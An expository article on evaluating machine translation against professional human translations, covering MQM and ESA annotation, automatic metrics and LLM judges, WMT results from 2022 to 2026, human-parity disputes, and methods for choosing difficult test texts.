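# Judging machine translations that match or exceed professional human quality

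## How translations are scored, and what "as good as a human" means

Machine translation is the translation of text by software. The software used to be built only for translation, but today it is often a general language model; "system" here means either. Evaluating a system means giving its translations a numerical score for quality, usually to help someone choose, such as a company buying a service or a researcher deciding which of two training methods to keep. For decades, evaluators compared a system's output with a professional's translation of the same text and assumed the professional's was better. Kim, Park and Kim (2026) found in *REBEAL* that evaluators can no longer assume this with the strongest systems.

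### References, and why one is not enough

A reference is a translation, normally by a professional, that evaluators compare with system output. With a good English reference, someone who reads English but no Chinese can judge an English translation of a Chinese text. A program can also compare two English texts far more easily than an English text with a Chinese one.

This method is weak because a sentence has many correct translations and a reference records only one. Suppose a German railway announces *Der Nachtzug nach Wien fällt heute aus*. One translator writes "The night train to Vienna is cancelled today." Another writes "Today's overnight service to Vienna will not run." Both are correct, but the only whole words they share are "to Vienna". If a system writes "The night train to Vienna is delayed today", its output differs from the first translation by one word, but passengers who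 read it would wrongly expect the train to run.

In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018) concluded that comparison with a reference is nearly useless for judging human translations, or machine translations close to them in quality. They also doubted the references, because crowd workers hired to translate often ran the text through an online system, and some handed in the result after light correction. Correcting machine output in this way is called post-editing, and a translation that a person makes without it is called a from-scratch translation.

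### Marking errors: MQM and ESA

In the more careful methods, people who know both languages look for mistakes without using a reference translation. The most detailed method in common use is MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), a catalogue of error types developed in two European research projects between 2012 and 2018. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, turned it into the scoring scheme that most later work uses.

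An annotator, ideally a professional translator, reads a document in order, one segment at a time. (A segment is the unit that gets a score, usually a sentence or a paragraph.) For every error the annotator highlights the words at fault, up to five errors per segment, and picks a category: accuracy, fluency, terminology, style, or local conventions such as date formats. Then comes a severity. A major error may confuse or mislead the reader. A minor one is noticeable but costs no meaning, and a neutral mark records a mere preference. If the text is too garbled for anyone to separate the errors, the annotator marks the whole segment as a "non-translation". Each mark carries a weight:

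| Severity | Category | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Major | Non-translation | 25 |
| Major | All others | 5 |
| Minor | Punctuation | 0.1 |
| Minor | All others | 1 |
| Neutral | All | 0 |

A segment's score is the sum of its error weights, averaged over annotators, and runs from 0 (no errors) to 25 (worst). A system's score is the average over its segments. Freitag and colleagues chose the weight of 5 for major errors by trying weights from 1 to 10 and keeping the one that best combined a stable ranking with the power to tell systems apart.

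Now let the railway add a second sentence, telling passengers that they can exchange their tickets free of charge until Friday. An invented system returns this, without a final full stop:

> The night train to Vienna is delayed today. Passengers can make an exchange of their tickets free of charge until Friday

Under MQM, "delayed" is a major mistranslation (5 points), "make an exchange of" is a minor style error (1), and the missing full stop is a minor punctuation error (0.1), for a total of 6.1. If a second annotator marks only the mistranslation, their total is 5, and the segment's score is the average, 5.55.

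ESA, or Error Span Annotation, is a cheaper alternative to MQM. In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) kept MQM's highlighting of errors and its split between major and minor ones, but dropped the error categories, which take training to apply. To mark an omission, the annotator clicks a special tag at the end of the segment. With all the marks still in view, the annotator then scores the segment on a slider from 0 to 100. The scale has four labelled points: no meaning preserved at 0, some at 33, most at 66, and perfect meaning and grammar at 100. In the tutorial's example, a German sentence means that the dog ran outside. The translation "The dog walked outside" should get 80, and "The dog stayed inside" should get 20.

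The rater marks one major and two minor errors in our train notice, then chooses a score. The translation keeps the destination and the ticket offer but loses the main fact, so either 50 or 35 would be reasonable.

The ESA slider score agreed better with expert MQM judgements than a score computed from the evaluators' marks. Kocmi and colleagues computed that score by subtracting 5 for each major error and 1 for each minor one, which gives the notice −7. If the text and its errors appeared twice, the score would fall to −14 even though the translation was no worse. This problem grows as evaluators move from sentences to paragraphs.

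On a sample of English–German output from 2023, ESA ranked 94.9% of system pairs in the same order as an independent expert MQM campaign. A new MQM run agreed with that campaign equally often, but a typical annotator spent 49 seconds on a paragraph, compared with 34 seconds for ESA.

Individual marks are much less reliable than these rankings. When Kocmi and colleagues had MQM annotators repeat their work two months later, the same person marked an overlapping stretch of text in only about 30% of cases. Totals also depend heavily on who does the marking. On the same translations, annotators marked 0.53 errors per segment in the fresh MQM run and 3.37 in the expert campaign. Annotators' skill partly explains such differences. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) found that an earlier ESA campaign had covered only 21% of the errors that highly skilled translators marked. A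 score of 85, or of 2.0, therefore means little outside the campaign that produced it. The informative figure is the difference between the scores of two systems that the same people judged on the same texts.

*Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) introduces the newest variant, contrastive ESA, in which the annotator sees several translations of a document side by side, marks errors in each, and scores each in steps of five. The score labels describe how much editing a translation still needs. A score of 85 or above means it needs little or no proofreading, and 45 to 60 means it is usable only after substantial revision.

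### Scoring without people

Human judgement is slow and expensive, so day to day developers rely on metrics, which are formulas or trained models that score translations numerically.

The oldest kind counts overlap with the reference. BLEU counts shared word sequences, and chrF counts shared character sequences. On the train notice, both would score "is delayed today" higher than "will not run" if the first translator's version were the reference. The same problem occurs with real translations. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (Toral, 2020) computed BLEU between three English versions of the same German news texts, two by people and one by a machine. The machine's version scored 35.9 against one of the human translations, while the two human translations scored 21.9 against each other.

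Trained metrics such as COMET and MetricX are neural networks that learn from past human judgements to predict the score an annotator would give. Many take the source, the translation and a reference as input. Others, called reference-free metrics or quality estimation, work without the reference. They cost less to run on new texts because nobody has to commission a reference translation first.

An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to find errors in a translation, score it, or compare it with another. The organisers of the 2024 evaluation campaign, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024), in *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, used one to score their own reference translations, and the Russian and Hindi ones scored lowest. The Russian agency revised its work. The Hindi agency insisted that its translations were flawless, but a few months later human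 annotators placed them well below the best systems. The judge had missed a weak Ukrainian reference, though. The format of the task affects how LLM judges perform, as it does with people. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) found that its judges generally ranked systems better when they were given two translations together, but missed more of the individual errors.

All of these tools are less reliable on human translations. Freitag and colleagues measured how closely the rankings from metrics entered in WMT's 2020 contest matched those from English–German MQM scores. The average rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, was 0.64 for machine translations alone and 0.12 when human translations were included.

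### WMT

Most of the public evidence comes from WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, which began in 2006 as a workshop and runs its evaluation as an open contest. The organisers collect texts originally written in the source language, and choose recent ones because they are less likely to be in the systems' training data. Translation agencies supply the reference translations. Research groups and companies submit their systems' output, the organisers add output from well-known language models and online services, and annotators score a large share of the total.

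In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) compared 60 systems over 30 language pairs, with human evaluation for half of those pairs. Professional annotators used ESA for most of the human-evaluated pairs and MQM for two.

Two habits make these data unusually valuable. WMT publishes everything, including sources, references, system output and individual human judgements, so anyone can rerun the analysis or train a metric on it. And annotators often score the human reference as if it were one more system, which puts people and machines on the same scale. (In 2025 the reference reached the winning cluster, the group of top systems whose scores do not differ significantly, in six of 15 pairs.)

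The method of human scoring has changed several times. Annotators rated adequacy (whether the meaning is preserved) and fluency in 2006, ranked competing outputs from 2008, gave single scores from 0 to 100 from 2017, and moved to ESA in 2024. For 2026, WMT (2026) announced contrastive evaluation across 23 language directions, encouraged post-editing to produce the references, and planned to use no human reference for many language pairs. A companion contest ranks automatic scorers by how well their scores correlate with the contrastive ESA scores (WMT, 2026).

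### Human parity

Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft gave two definitions of human parity. Under the intuitive one, a machine has reached parity if a bilingual person judges its translation to be equivalent in quality to a human's. They adopted the statistical one, under which a machine has reached parity on a whole test set if there is no statistically significant difference between the scores people give its translations and the scores they give the human ones.

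They cautioned that parity does not mean that the machine is better or that its output is free of errors, since two translations can be equally flawed. Parity holds relative to a particular set of human translations and does not carry over to other subject areas or language pairs. A system at parity on Chinese news may be poor at Chinese contracts, or at news in Icelandic.

The statistical definition also makes parity easier to claim with a weak test, because a small or noisy evaluation finds few significant differences. In Toral's data on English to Russian, four translators together preferred the human version significantly more often than the machine's, but only one of the four showed a significant preference individually. A study that had hired any one of the other three alone would have reported parity.

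The disputes that followed ran from 2018 to 2021. Microsoft's claim for Chinese to English came first. The same year, a Czech system at WMT significantly outscored the human reference, though the organisers warned against reading this as parity. Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020), in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, retested the Chinese data with professional translators, who significantly preferred the human version when they could read whole documents. Half of the Chinese texts in the original test had also been translated from English, which probably made them easier for a machine to translate. WMT 2019 brought three more claims. Toral re-examined them and upheld only the one for English to German, finding parity where WMT had reported superiority. Popel, Tomkova and colleagues (2020), in *Transforming machine translation*, found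 that their system CUBBITT preserved the meaning of English news in Czech significantly better than a professional agency did, but judges still rated the human translations as more fluent. Freitag and colleagues had professionals use MQM to evaluate human translations and the leading systems of 2020. Every human translation, including one that WMT's crowd workers had ranked last, came out ahead of every machine in both language pairs.

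### Better than whom?

Much of the dispute came from confusing three claims of very different strength. The weakest is that a system is better than the particular reference translation ordered for the test. Hassan and colleagues compared their best system with three human translations of the same Chinese news. In the pooled results, the system averaged 69.0 out of 100. It tied with a new from-scratch translation ordered from a vendor (68.5) and significantly beat both a post-edited translation (67.3) and the original WMT reference (62.1). If they had used only the original reference, they could have claimed that their system beat humans. The result also depended on the reference in Toral's German-to-English evaluation, where translators saw no significant difference between the machine and one human translation but clearly preferred the other human translation to the machine.

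One translation per text cannot show that a system is better than a typical professional. That would take several translators, representative of people who do such work for a living, working under ordinary deadlines and pay. WMT usually has one reference per language pair, occasionally two, from whichever agency a sponsor hired. This mattered less when machines were far behind. In the English–German data of Freitag and colleagues, two standard human translations had MQM scores of 0.75 and 0.91, and the best system was well behind at 2.02, so comparing it with either translation would have given the same result. When the gap between human and machine is as small as the gap between two translators, the choice of translator can decide the result.

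The strongest claim is that a system translates better than the best a professional can do with enough time, knowledge of the subject and a second person to revise the draft. Beating agency translations, however often, cannot establish this, because someone might still commission a better human translation. Läubli and colleagues took a small step towards testing the claim by commissioning a second professional translation of the Chinese news and having a native English speaker check it. A serious test would require commissioning the best translation people can produce and finding annotators able to recognise it.

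## Where human translations rank against machines now

WMT's results are relevant only to the weakest of these claims, that a system beats the particular human translation commissioned for the test. Until 2023, the human translation mostly ranked first. It now ranks first in some language pairs and behind as many as ten systems in others.

### 2022 to 2024: from first place to the middle

Kim and colleagues collected the results of WMT's MQM campaigns for these three years. Lower scores are better, and only scores in the same row are comparable.

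| Year | Language pair | Human rank | Human score | Best system's score | Human segments with an error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | English–German (two translations) | 1 and 3 of 16 | 0.64 and 0.91 | 0.79 | 30.3% and 35.6% |
| 2022 | English–Russian | 1 of 16 | 1.22 | 1.47 | 40.5% |
| 2022 | English–Chinese | 1 of 13 | 1.42 | 1.57 | 86.2% |
| 2023 | English–German | 1 of 13 | 3.09 | 3.81 | 58.9% |
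| 2023 | Hebrew–English | 1 of 13 | 1.18 | 1.33 | 30.2% |
| 2023 | Chinese–English | 12 of 16 | 4.86 | 2.10 | 86.7% |
| 2024 | English–German (two translations) | 6 and 9 of 19 | 1.96 and 2.23 | 1.69 | 41.9% and 47.6% |
| 2024 | English–Spanish | 8 of 15 | 0.55 | 0.12 | 18.6% |
| 2024 | Japanese–Chinese | 2 of 15 | 1.38 | 1.25 | 31.8% |

A human translation came first in five of the six pairs in 2022 and 2023 and in none of the three in 2024. The change was less sudden than that count suggests. Only English–German appears in all three years. English–Spanish and Japanese–Chinese appear only in 2024, so these data can't show where a human translation would have ranked in those pairs earlier.

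The margins for German are also small. In 2022 the better human translation beat the best system by 0.15 points. In 2024 the best system beat the better human translation by 0.27, the same as the gap between that year's two human translations. The gap is wider for Spanish. GPT-4's error score of 0.12 amounts to about one minor error in every eight segments, and the human translation's score is more than four times as high.

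The 2023 Chinese–English result is an outlier. The human translation ranked twelfth, with more than twice the best system's penalty, while human translations ranked first in the other two language pairs that year. The most likely reason is that the Chinese–English human translation was poor.

The last column shows that between 19% and 87% of the human segments contained at least one marked error, but Kim and colleagues warn that this spread reflects annotation practice as much as quality. Annotators also marked the most errors in machine output for the two language pairs at the top of the range, and in one of them, English–Chinese, three people annotated every segment. The error rate doesn't predict the rank either. The Chinese translation, with at least one error in 86% of its segments, came first, and the Spanish one, with at least one in 19%, came eighth.

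Many of the errors in human references are trivial. Typing and punctuation errors occurred at a median rate of 143 per thousand segments, and annotators rated about 1% of them major. Added content is rarer, at 22 per thousand, but it occurred in every reference and was major about half the time. Wrong names made up between 3% and 15% of the errors in the three language pairs where annotators counted them separately. Usually only one name in a segment was wrong, which was the kind of error metrics handled worst in Kim and colleagues' experiments with deliberately corrupted references.

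### 2025: first in six pairs out of 15

The 2025 campaign covered far more language pairs. Kocmi and colleagues published the scores below, which come from ESA except in the two pairs marked MQM. "Crowd" annotators are bilingual native speakers with strong records on the platform of Toloka AI, a data-labelling company. "University" annotators are linguists, researchers, students and others at Charles University in Prague.

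| Language pair | Human score | Best system | Systems scoring higher than the human | Annotators |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English–Icelandic | 87.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 77.6 | 0 | translators |
| English–Estonian | 83.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 78.8 | 0 | translators |
| English–Japanese | 89.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 85.8 | 0 | translators or linguists |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | GPT-4.1, 77.0 | 0 | crowd |
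| Japanese–Chinese (MQM) | 3.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 4.4 | 0 | translators |
| English–Korean (MQM) | 1.9 | Shy-hunyuan-MT, 2.5 | 0 | translators |
| English–Maasai | 9.6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 9.8 | 1 | crowd |
| English–Bhojpuri | 92.6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 94.9 | 1 | crowd |
| English–Czech | 84.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 88.7 | 3 | university |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 90.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 92.9 | 4 | university |
| English–Serbian | 88.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 94.2 | 5 | crowd |
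| English–Ukrainian | 87.3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 90.3 | 6 | crowd |
| Czech–German | 82.8 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 90.7 | 8 | university |
| English–Russian | 70.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 83.4 | 9 | crowd |
| English–Chinese | 82.1 | Algharb, 88.4 | 10 | translators or linguists |

The human translation ranked first on its own in five language pairs. In Korean it shared the top cluster with Gemini and Shy-hunyuan-MT, a small system built for translation. In the other nine pairs at least one system scored higher, though some of those leads, such as DeepSeek-V3's over the human Czech translation, are too small to be significant.

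Two of these ranks deserve little weight. In Maasai, annotators gave every entry less than 10 points out of 100, so Gemini ranked first among unusable translations. In Egyptian Arabic, the human translation ranked first because of the news texts. Gemini outscored it on fiction, social media posts and speech, but got only 0.9 out of 100 on news. Gemini had probably translated the news into Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian dialect, a mistake that Kocmi and colleagues report for systems in this language pair. Annotators had instructions to give 0 to text in the wrong language.

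There are also large differences between kinds of text behind other overall ranks. The human Estonian translation won because of fiction, where it scored 96.8 against Gemini's 72.3, while Gemini was ahead on social media posts and speech. The fiction in the English test set was two chapters of one amateur story. The Icelandic translation was the most convincing human win of the year because it led every system on all four kinds of text.

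### 2026: first overall, in a pool of unlike entries

A human translation is back at the top in the 2026 data. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo et al., 2026) recomputed the standings of 44 entries over 16 language pairs from WMT's released annotations. From-scratch human translation came first, and human post-editing came eighth when scores were averaged over segments and second when averaged over documents.

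The human translations' first place in the pooled ranking need not mean that people have overtaken the machines again. Only six of the 16 language pairs include a human translation: Czech–German, Chinese–Japanese, and English into German, Estonian, Icelandic and Japanese. The human translation had already ranked first in 2025 for Estonian, Icelandic and Japanese, but had trailed eight systems for Czech–German. For English–German, the two human translations ranked sixth and ninth in 2024, and the 2025 campaign included no human evaluation. The pairs without a human translation include Russian and Ukrainian, where it did badly in 2025. Human translations could therefore rank first overall by winning the same three pairs as before, even if they lost some of the others.

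Another problem with pooling is that each entry's average depends on which texts the annotators happened to score. Kanojia and colleagues' own entry can be used to measure this effect. For each document, they chose the most promising translation from the output of seven models as a substitute for a human reference, and annotators scored these machine-made references in all 16 pairs. The references averaged 75.8 points overall, 78.0 on segments that also had a from-scratch translation, and 74.7 on segments that also had a post-edited one. So the from-scratch entry probably had easier texts or more lenient annotators. On identical segments, the from-scratch translations beat the machine-made references by 5.7 points and the post-edited translations beat them by 5.8, so the whole gap between first and eighth place may come from the choice of texts.

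The source material also matters. Of the 3,277 documents in the study, 2,706 came with a video or a screenshot, and annotators judged the translations against those. The spoken documents were translated from automatic transcripts that contained recognition errors. The from-scratch translations scored about the same on speech (83.4) as on everything else (83.8), but the machine-made references scored 69.2 on speech and 80.2 on everything else. Part of that gap came from the selection method, which often kept the output of weaker models. But strong systems also scored lower on documents with a video or screenshot. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 74.7 on those and 88.6 on text-only documents. On software texts, which have neither, Kanojia and colleagues found no significant difference between their references and from-scratch translation.

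Human translations don't always win when annotators can watch the video. Annotators also watched it in 2025, yet the human translation scored below the best system on speech in 12 of the 13 ESA pairs with a human entry, all except Icelandic. The 12 include both pairs with Czech as the source, even though someone had corrected the Czech transcript against the video before the human translations were made. The worst case was English–Russian, where the human translation scored 49.5 and the best system 77.0. The brief had told translators to work from the video and use the transcript only as a guide. A translator who relied on the transcript instead would get a score like that, but the data don't prove that this happened.

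### Why a human translation loses

The easiest explanation to believe for human translations scoring below machines is that they were done hurriedly or cheaply, and it fits some of the results well. Kocmi and colleagues caution that the professionals' work in 2025 did not necessarily get the editing that sworn or published translations receive. Quality also varied within each language. The Russian translation matched Gemini on fiction (91.5 against 91.4), but its score dropped sharply on speech. The Serbian one scored slightly above Gemini on news but almost 15 points below GPT-4.1 on fiction. Patches of careless work would explain this better than people simply being less able than machines, which should produce a steadier gap.

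The number of systems that beat the human translation also helps explain the result. When only the best system does, as in Bhojpuri, the natural explanation is that the system is very good. When ten of 18 do, as in Chinese, the human translation may be poor, although the result would be the same if the systems were all strong.

One weak translator cannot explain everything, however. WMT had two German translations in 2024 and both lost to the same five systems.

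Weak reference translations are also hard to catch in advance. Kocmi and colleagues had two LLM judges score the 2025 references, and the Russian and Icelandic ones scored lowest. Human annotators agreed about the Russian one, but they ranked the Icelandic one first in its language pair by ten points. Command A, one of the two judges, had not been optimised for Icelandic, and it scored that translation 15 points lower than the other judge did.

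Hidden post-editing is a weaker explanation. The 2025 brief prohibited both post-editing and computer-aided translation tools, and warned that the organisers could detect post-edited work and would reject it. If a translator broke the rule anyway, the effect on quality would depend on the system they started from. Light corrections to a mediocre system's output would leave the result somewhere between that system and the leaders, which is where several references ended up. Careful corrections to a good system's output need not lower its quality, judging by the openly post-edited translations of 2026. An evaluator can check for hidden post-editing by comparing the reference with the output of the online services available when the translator did the work, and looking for an unusually close match to one of them.

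The choice of annotators is a more plausible explanation. WMT's crowd workers had badly misjudged a human translation in 2020, and Freitag and colleagues blamed earlier false claims of parity on hasty evaluation practice, such as showing isolated sentences to inexperienced raters. The 2025 table shows a similar pattern. The human translation reached the top cluster in five of the six language pairs judged by professional translators or linguists, but in only one of the nine judged by crowd or university annotators (Egyptian Arabic). For Czech–German and English–Czech, the campaign's statistics list a single annotator each.

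This pattern is suggestive, but other factors could explain it. Systems may be weaker in Icelandic and Estonian than in Russian, and a sponsor who pays for professional annotators may also pay for better translators.

A machine translation researcher with experience of human translation directly checked the official annotations for one language pair, English–Serbian, by re-annotating 40 of the documents in nine versions each. The official annotations were erratic. Annotators had failed to mark words that do not exist in Serbian and had marked correct passages as errors. They had marked 19.2% of the words in the human translation, while the researcher marked 7.8%. For Claude 4, the share of marked words rose from 9.1% to 15.2%, and its score fell from 85.9 to 63.2. The official scores had put GPT-4.1 and Gemini ahead of the human translation on these documents, but the new scores left only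 Gemini ahead, by half a point.

The same researcher tested whether error marking favours literal translations. An annotator who only marks errors penalises free renderings that fail but gives no credit for those that succeed, so the researcher also marked passages that departed from the English wording, kept its full meaning and sounded completely natural. These made up 4.2% of the words in the human translation, 3.6% in Gemini's, about 1% in GPT-4.1's and 0.3% in Claude's. Error marking therefore undervalues the human translation compared with the more literal systems. This hardly affects the comparison with Gemini, which stayed ahead of the human translation after the researcher added credit for good passages. Google's GemTrans translated most freely, with 5.7% of its words in such passages, but it also made many grammatical mistakes.

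The human translation had the top fiction score in Estonian, Icelandic and Ukrainian, but trailed well behind in Serbian and Czech. These mixed results don't clearly show that a preference for literal translations decides the rankings. If it did, human translations should do worst on fiction, where a good translator moves furthest from the source.

The remaining explanation is that the machines have improved. Human translations into German ranked first under MQM in 2022 and 2023 but sixth and ninth in 2024. Careless marking is a less likely cause there because MQM is the more demanding protocol. In Serbian, Gemini kept its lead even under an annotator who rated the human translation far more favorably than the official annotators had. Systems that outscore an agency's translation can still make obvious mistakes. In English–Russian, where nine systems outscored the human translation, a set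 of 465 hand-written test items showed the leading systems copying English word order, misusing verb forms and translating set phrases rigidly. The test's developers compared these faults to those in a beginner's assignments.

Bad human translations probably explain the results for Chinese–English in 2023 and for the Russian speech texts in 2025. Unreliable annotation explains much of why the Serbian human translation did poorly against mid-ranked systems. The simplest explanation for German in 2024, and for Gemini's lead in Serbian, is that the best systems now produce better translations than WMT usually receives from agencies.

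### What to record about a human translation

Anyone using a human translation as a benchmark should first record who translated it, at what rate and to what deadline, how many people shared the work, and whether a second person revised it. These details should be recorded separately for each kind of text, since a single "human" entry can combine translations from several sources. In the Czech test set, for example, the translations of school exercises came from a different project than the rest.

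The record should also state whether the translator worked from scratch or corrected machine output and, if they corrected it, which system produced the draft. It should list what the translator could see (the video, the screenshots, a raw or corrected transcript) and what the systems received. Otherwise, a reader cannot tell whether a better translation came from greater skill or better information.

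The evaluator should have the same annotators who score the systems also score the human translation, as if it were another system and on the same segments. The evaluator should then describe the annotators' background and report the result by language pair and kind of text, not just as a pooled rank like the one for 2026.

A second independent human translation of at least part of the test set is worth paying for. In the 2024 German data, the two human translations were 0.27 MQM points apart, so a system that beats one of them by less than that may owe its lead to the choice of translation agency.

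## Choosing texts hard enough to separate strong systems

Even a well-documented human translation is a poor benchmark if the texts are so easy that every strong system translates them almost perfectly. By 2024, many of WMT's texts were that easy. Proietti, Perrella and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty*, found that the best system for each language almost always had an ESA score between 90 and 100 in that year's campaign. Developers have the same problem with training data. Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues (2026), in *North Small Translate*, report that Cohere's translation model translated more than 90% of the training documents without a major error after only the first of its five training stages.

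### Why easy texts hide differences

Suppose two systems translate the same 100 segments and differ on only ten of them:

| | 90 easy segments | 10 hard segments | All 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System A | 95 | 80 | 93.5 |
| System B | 95 | 60 | 91.5 |

System B does much worse on the hard segments, but its average is only 2 points lower. Suppose annotators' inconsistency typically shifts the difference between A and B on any one segment by 15 points, in a random direction. Averaging over *n* segments divides that error by √*n*, so over all 100 segments it is 1.5 points, nearly as large as the 2-point gap. On the ten hard segments alone, the error is larger, about 4.7 points, but the gap is 20 points.

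The ten hard segments therefore give a clearer answer than the full set. To get an equally clear answer from the original mix, the evaluator would need about 1,000 segments. (A real sample-size calculation would use the error measured in a pilot.)

Texts can also be too hard. If every system fails on everything, as happened with Maasai in 2025, the scores bunch together at the bottom of the scale.

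### Estimating difficulty before anyone annotates

An evaluator with a large pool of texts needs to find the hard ones without paying people to score translations of all of them. Proietti and colleagues define a text's difficulty as the quality score that a given translator's version in a given language receives, with a lower score meaning a harder text. If a system's German translations of two texts score 60 and 90, the first text is harder for that system in German, though it may not be for another system or in Japanese. A difficulty estimator has to predict this score without access to the translation.

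To test estimators, they took one system and one language at a time and ranked the texts by predicted score and by human score. They compared the two rankings with Kendall's τ, which is roughly the share of text pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite orders. They then averaged τ over the systems for each language, and over languages. On the 2024 WMT data with ESA scores, the main results were:

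| Estimator | Basis of the prediction | Average τ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Word rarity | how uncommon the words are | −0.040 |
| Syntactic complexity | depth of the sentence's grammatical tree | 0.080 |
| LLM judge (Command A) | a prompt asking how much proficiency the translation requires | 0.104 |
| Text length | number of tokens (words or word pieces) | 0.121 |
| Artificial crowd | four other models' translations, scored by a reference-free metric | 0.177 |
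| Sentinel-src-24 | a neural network trained on WMT scores up to 2023 | 0.182 |
| Upper bound for one score per text | the human scores themselves | 0.224 |

Sentinel-src-24 predicted difficulty best, and it takes much less computation than the artificial crowd because it doesn't need any translations. The download page for its successor, Hugging Face's *Translation Difficulty Estimators*, gives an example in which lower scores mean harder text. "Please sign the form" scores 0.56, and a sentence about someone who "spilled the beans, then backpedaled" scores −0.08.

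A τ of 0.182 is still low: the estimator puts two texts in the right order of difficulty about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Even the upper bound corresponds to only 61%, because different systems struggle with different texts and a single score per text can't capture that. Such an estimator is unreliable for any one text but can still be useful for picking a few hundred from a large pool. When Proietti and colleagues used Sentinel to select hard subsets of the 2024 texts, average human scores fell well below those for random subsets. Selecting by length or with an LLM judge did little better than chance.

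Texts that are hard for machines are not always hard for people. The difficulty rankings of four systems correlated with one another at 0.15 to 0.22, but with the human translator's ranking at only 0.11 to 0.14. A test set chosen to be hard for machines may therefore favour the human translation when evaluators score it alongside the systems' translations.

### How WMT chose its texts in 2025

For the 2025 campaign, Kocmi and colleagues used Sentinel-src-25, a version also trained on the 2024 scores, to estimate the difficulty of each paragraph. They averaged the estimates over each document, kept the hardest documents, and then discarded garbled ones by hand. For speech, they took a clip of 30 to 50 seconds from each of about 2,700 YouTube videos per language. They discarded 90% of the clips at the sampling stage and about two thirds of the rest by hand. For English news, they took only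 opinion pieces, which tend to have a more complex style than reports of events. They had too little fiction, dialogue and educational material to select from, so they used those texts without estimating difficulty.

Another selection came after the systems had translated everything. Annotators scored only half of the material, the segments whose translations differed most from one another as measured by chrF. When all the systems translate a segment in nearly the same words, scoring it takes as much work as scoring any other segment but adds little to the ranking.

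The resulting scores were well spread out. Most segments still had at least one translation that scored 90 or more, but the top entry averaged 90 or more in only five of the 14 language pairs scored with ESA, and mid-ranked systems often scored 60 or below. In 12 of the 16 pairs with human evaluation, a single entry finished significantly ahead of the next. In English–Italian, however, four systems shared first place with scores between 78.7 and 79.4, so the texts were hard enough to lower the scores but did not separate the leaders.

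It is unclear how much of the spread came from the selection, because the systems, annotators and some of the languages were also new that year, and nobody scored an unselected set for comparison. Fiction, which was not selected for difficulty, is the nearest thing to a control. Its top score was higher than that of any other kind of text in 11 of the 12 language pairs that included it. In Japanese, for example, the best entry scored 98.4 on fiction and 88.9 on news. The exception was Icelandic, with 87.4 on fiction and 88.4 on news. Kocmi and colleagues suggest that the lack of difficulty selection may explain fiction's high scores, but the scoring method may also explain them, since annotators who mark errors can give high scores to prose that is correct but flat.

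### Instructions, file formats and video in 2026

Evaluators can also make the task harder without choosing harder texts. For 2026, WMT (2026) planned to attach instructions to each sample. Some might specify formal or informal address, supply a glossary, or require the system to keep an exaggerated spelling such as "yuhuuuuuu". Others would require it to translate a document inside a JSON, HTML or CSV file and produce valid output in the same format. Kocmi (2026) told participants on the contest's mailing list that annotators would see the same instructions and mark failures to follow them. Systems that cannot take instructions could still compete.

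The plan also kept the videos and screenshots that annotators had used in 2025 to judge speech and social media posts.

Structured documents can separate systems that score the same on ordinary texts. Cohere published results with North Small Translate in which an LLM judge gave both Mistral Large 3 and Qwen 3.5 397B a score of 81.6 on the WMT 2026 texts. On structured documents, Mistral scored 93.8 and Qwen 59.4. Cohere competes with the developers of both systems, and its paper discloses that the lead author is also a WMT organiser. But Cohere had little reason to exaggerate a gap between two of its rivals.

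Whether such a gap should count depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A company translating its website cannot use output that breaks the page, even if the wording is good. A researcher who wants to know which model translates Czech better should score formatting separately. The same question applies to speech. Cohere made its own transcripts of the English videos but used the official ones for Czech and Chinese, so its scores on English speech also depend on its speech recogniser.

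### Selecting against particular systems

The most direct way to find hard texts is to look for ones that a system gets wrong, but this biases the comparison against that system. Zouhar, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Difficult-to-Translate Texts*, provide the data to show how much. In their method, a language model writes an English text, receives the target system's translation, and revises the text to make it harder. After ten rounds, the program keeps the version with the worst translation, as scored by automatic judges. The table gives average quality scores over five target languages for three systems, each tested on texts aimed at itself and at the others:

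| Texts written to defeat | Gemma 3 | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody (ordinary WMT 2024 texts) | 89.3 | 89.9 | 89.2 |
| Gemma 3 | 54.6 | 68.8 | 66.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 65.8 | 58.9 | 66.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 64.9 | 67.3 | 57.1 |
| All three, plus Google Translate | 59.4 | 63.1 | 62.4 |

Gemma 3 and Gemini 2.0 score less than a point apart on ordinary texts. Gemma trails by 14 points on texts written to make it fail, and leads by 7 on texts written to make Gemini fail. Each system does worst on the texts written against it, so an evaluator who builds a test from one candidate's failures has largely decided the result in advance.

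Targeting all the candidates together removes much of this bias, but only among the systems included. OpenAI's o4-mini was not a target, and it scored 76.5 on the texts in the last row, more than 13 points above Gemini 2.0. On ordinary texts it led by 2 points. Some of the larger lead may reflect real ability, but an evaluator cannot tell how much. Evaluators who select texts based on translations should therefore use translations from all of the systems under comparison or from none of them. The same applies to the Last Translation Benchmark, which includes only examples that at least eight of ten machine translations got wrong (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026).

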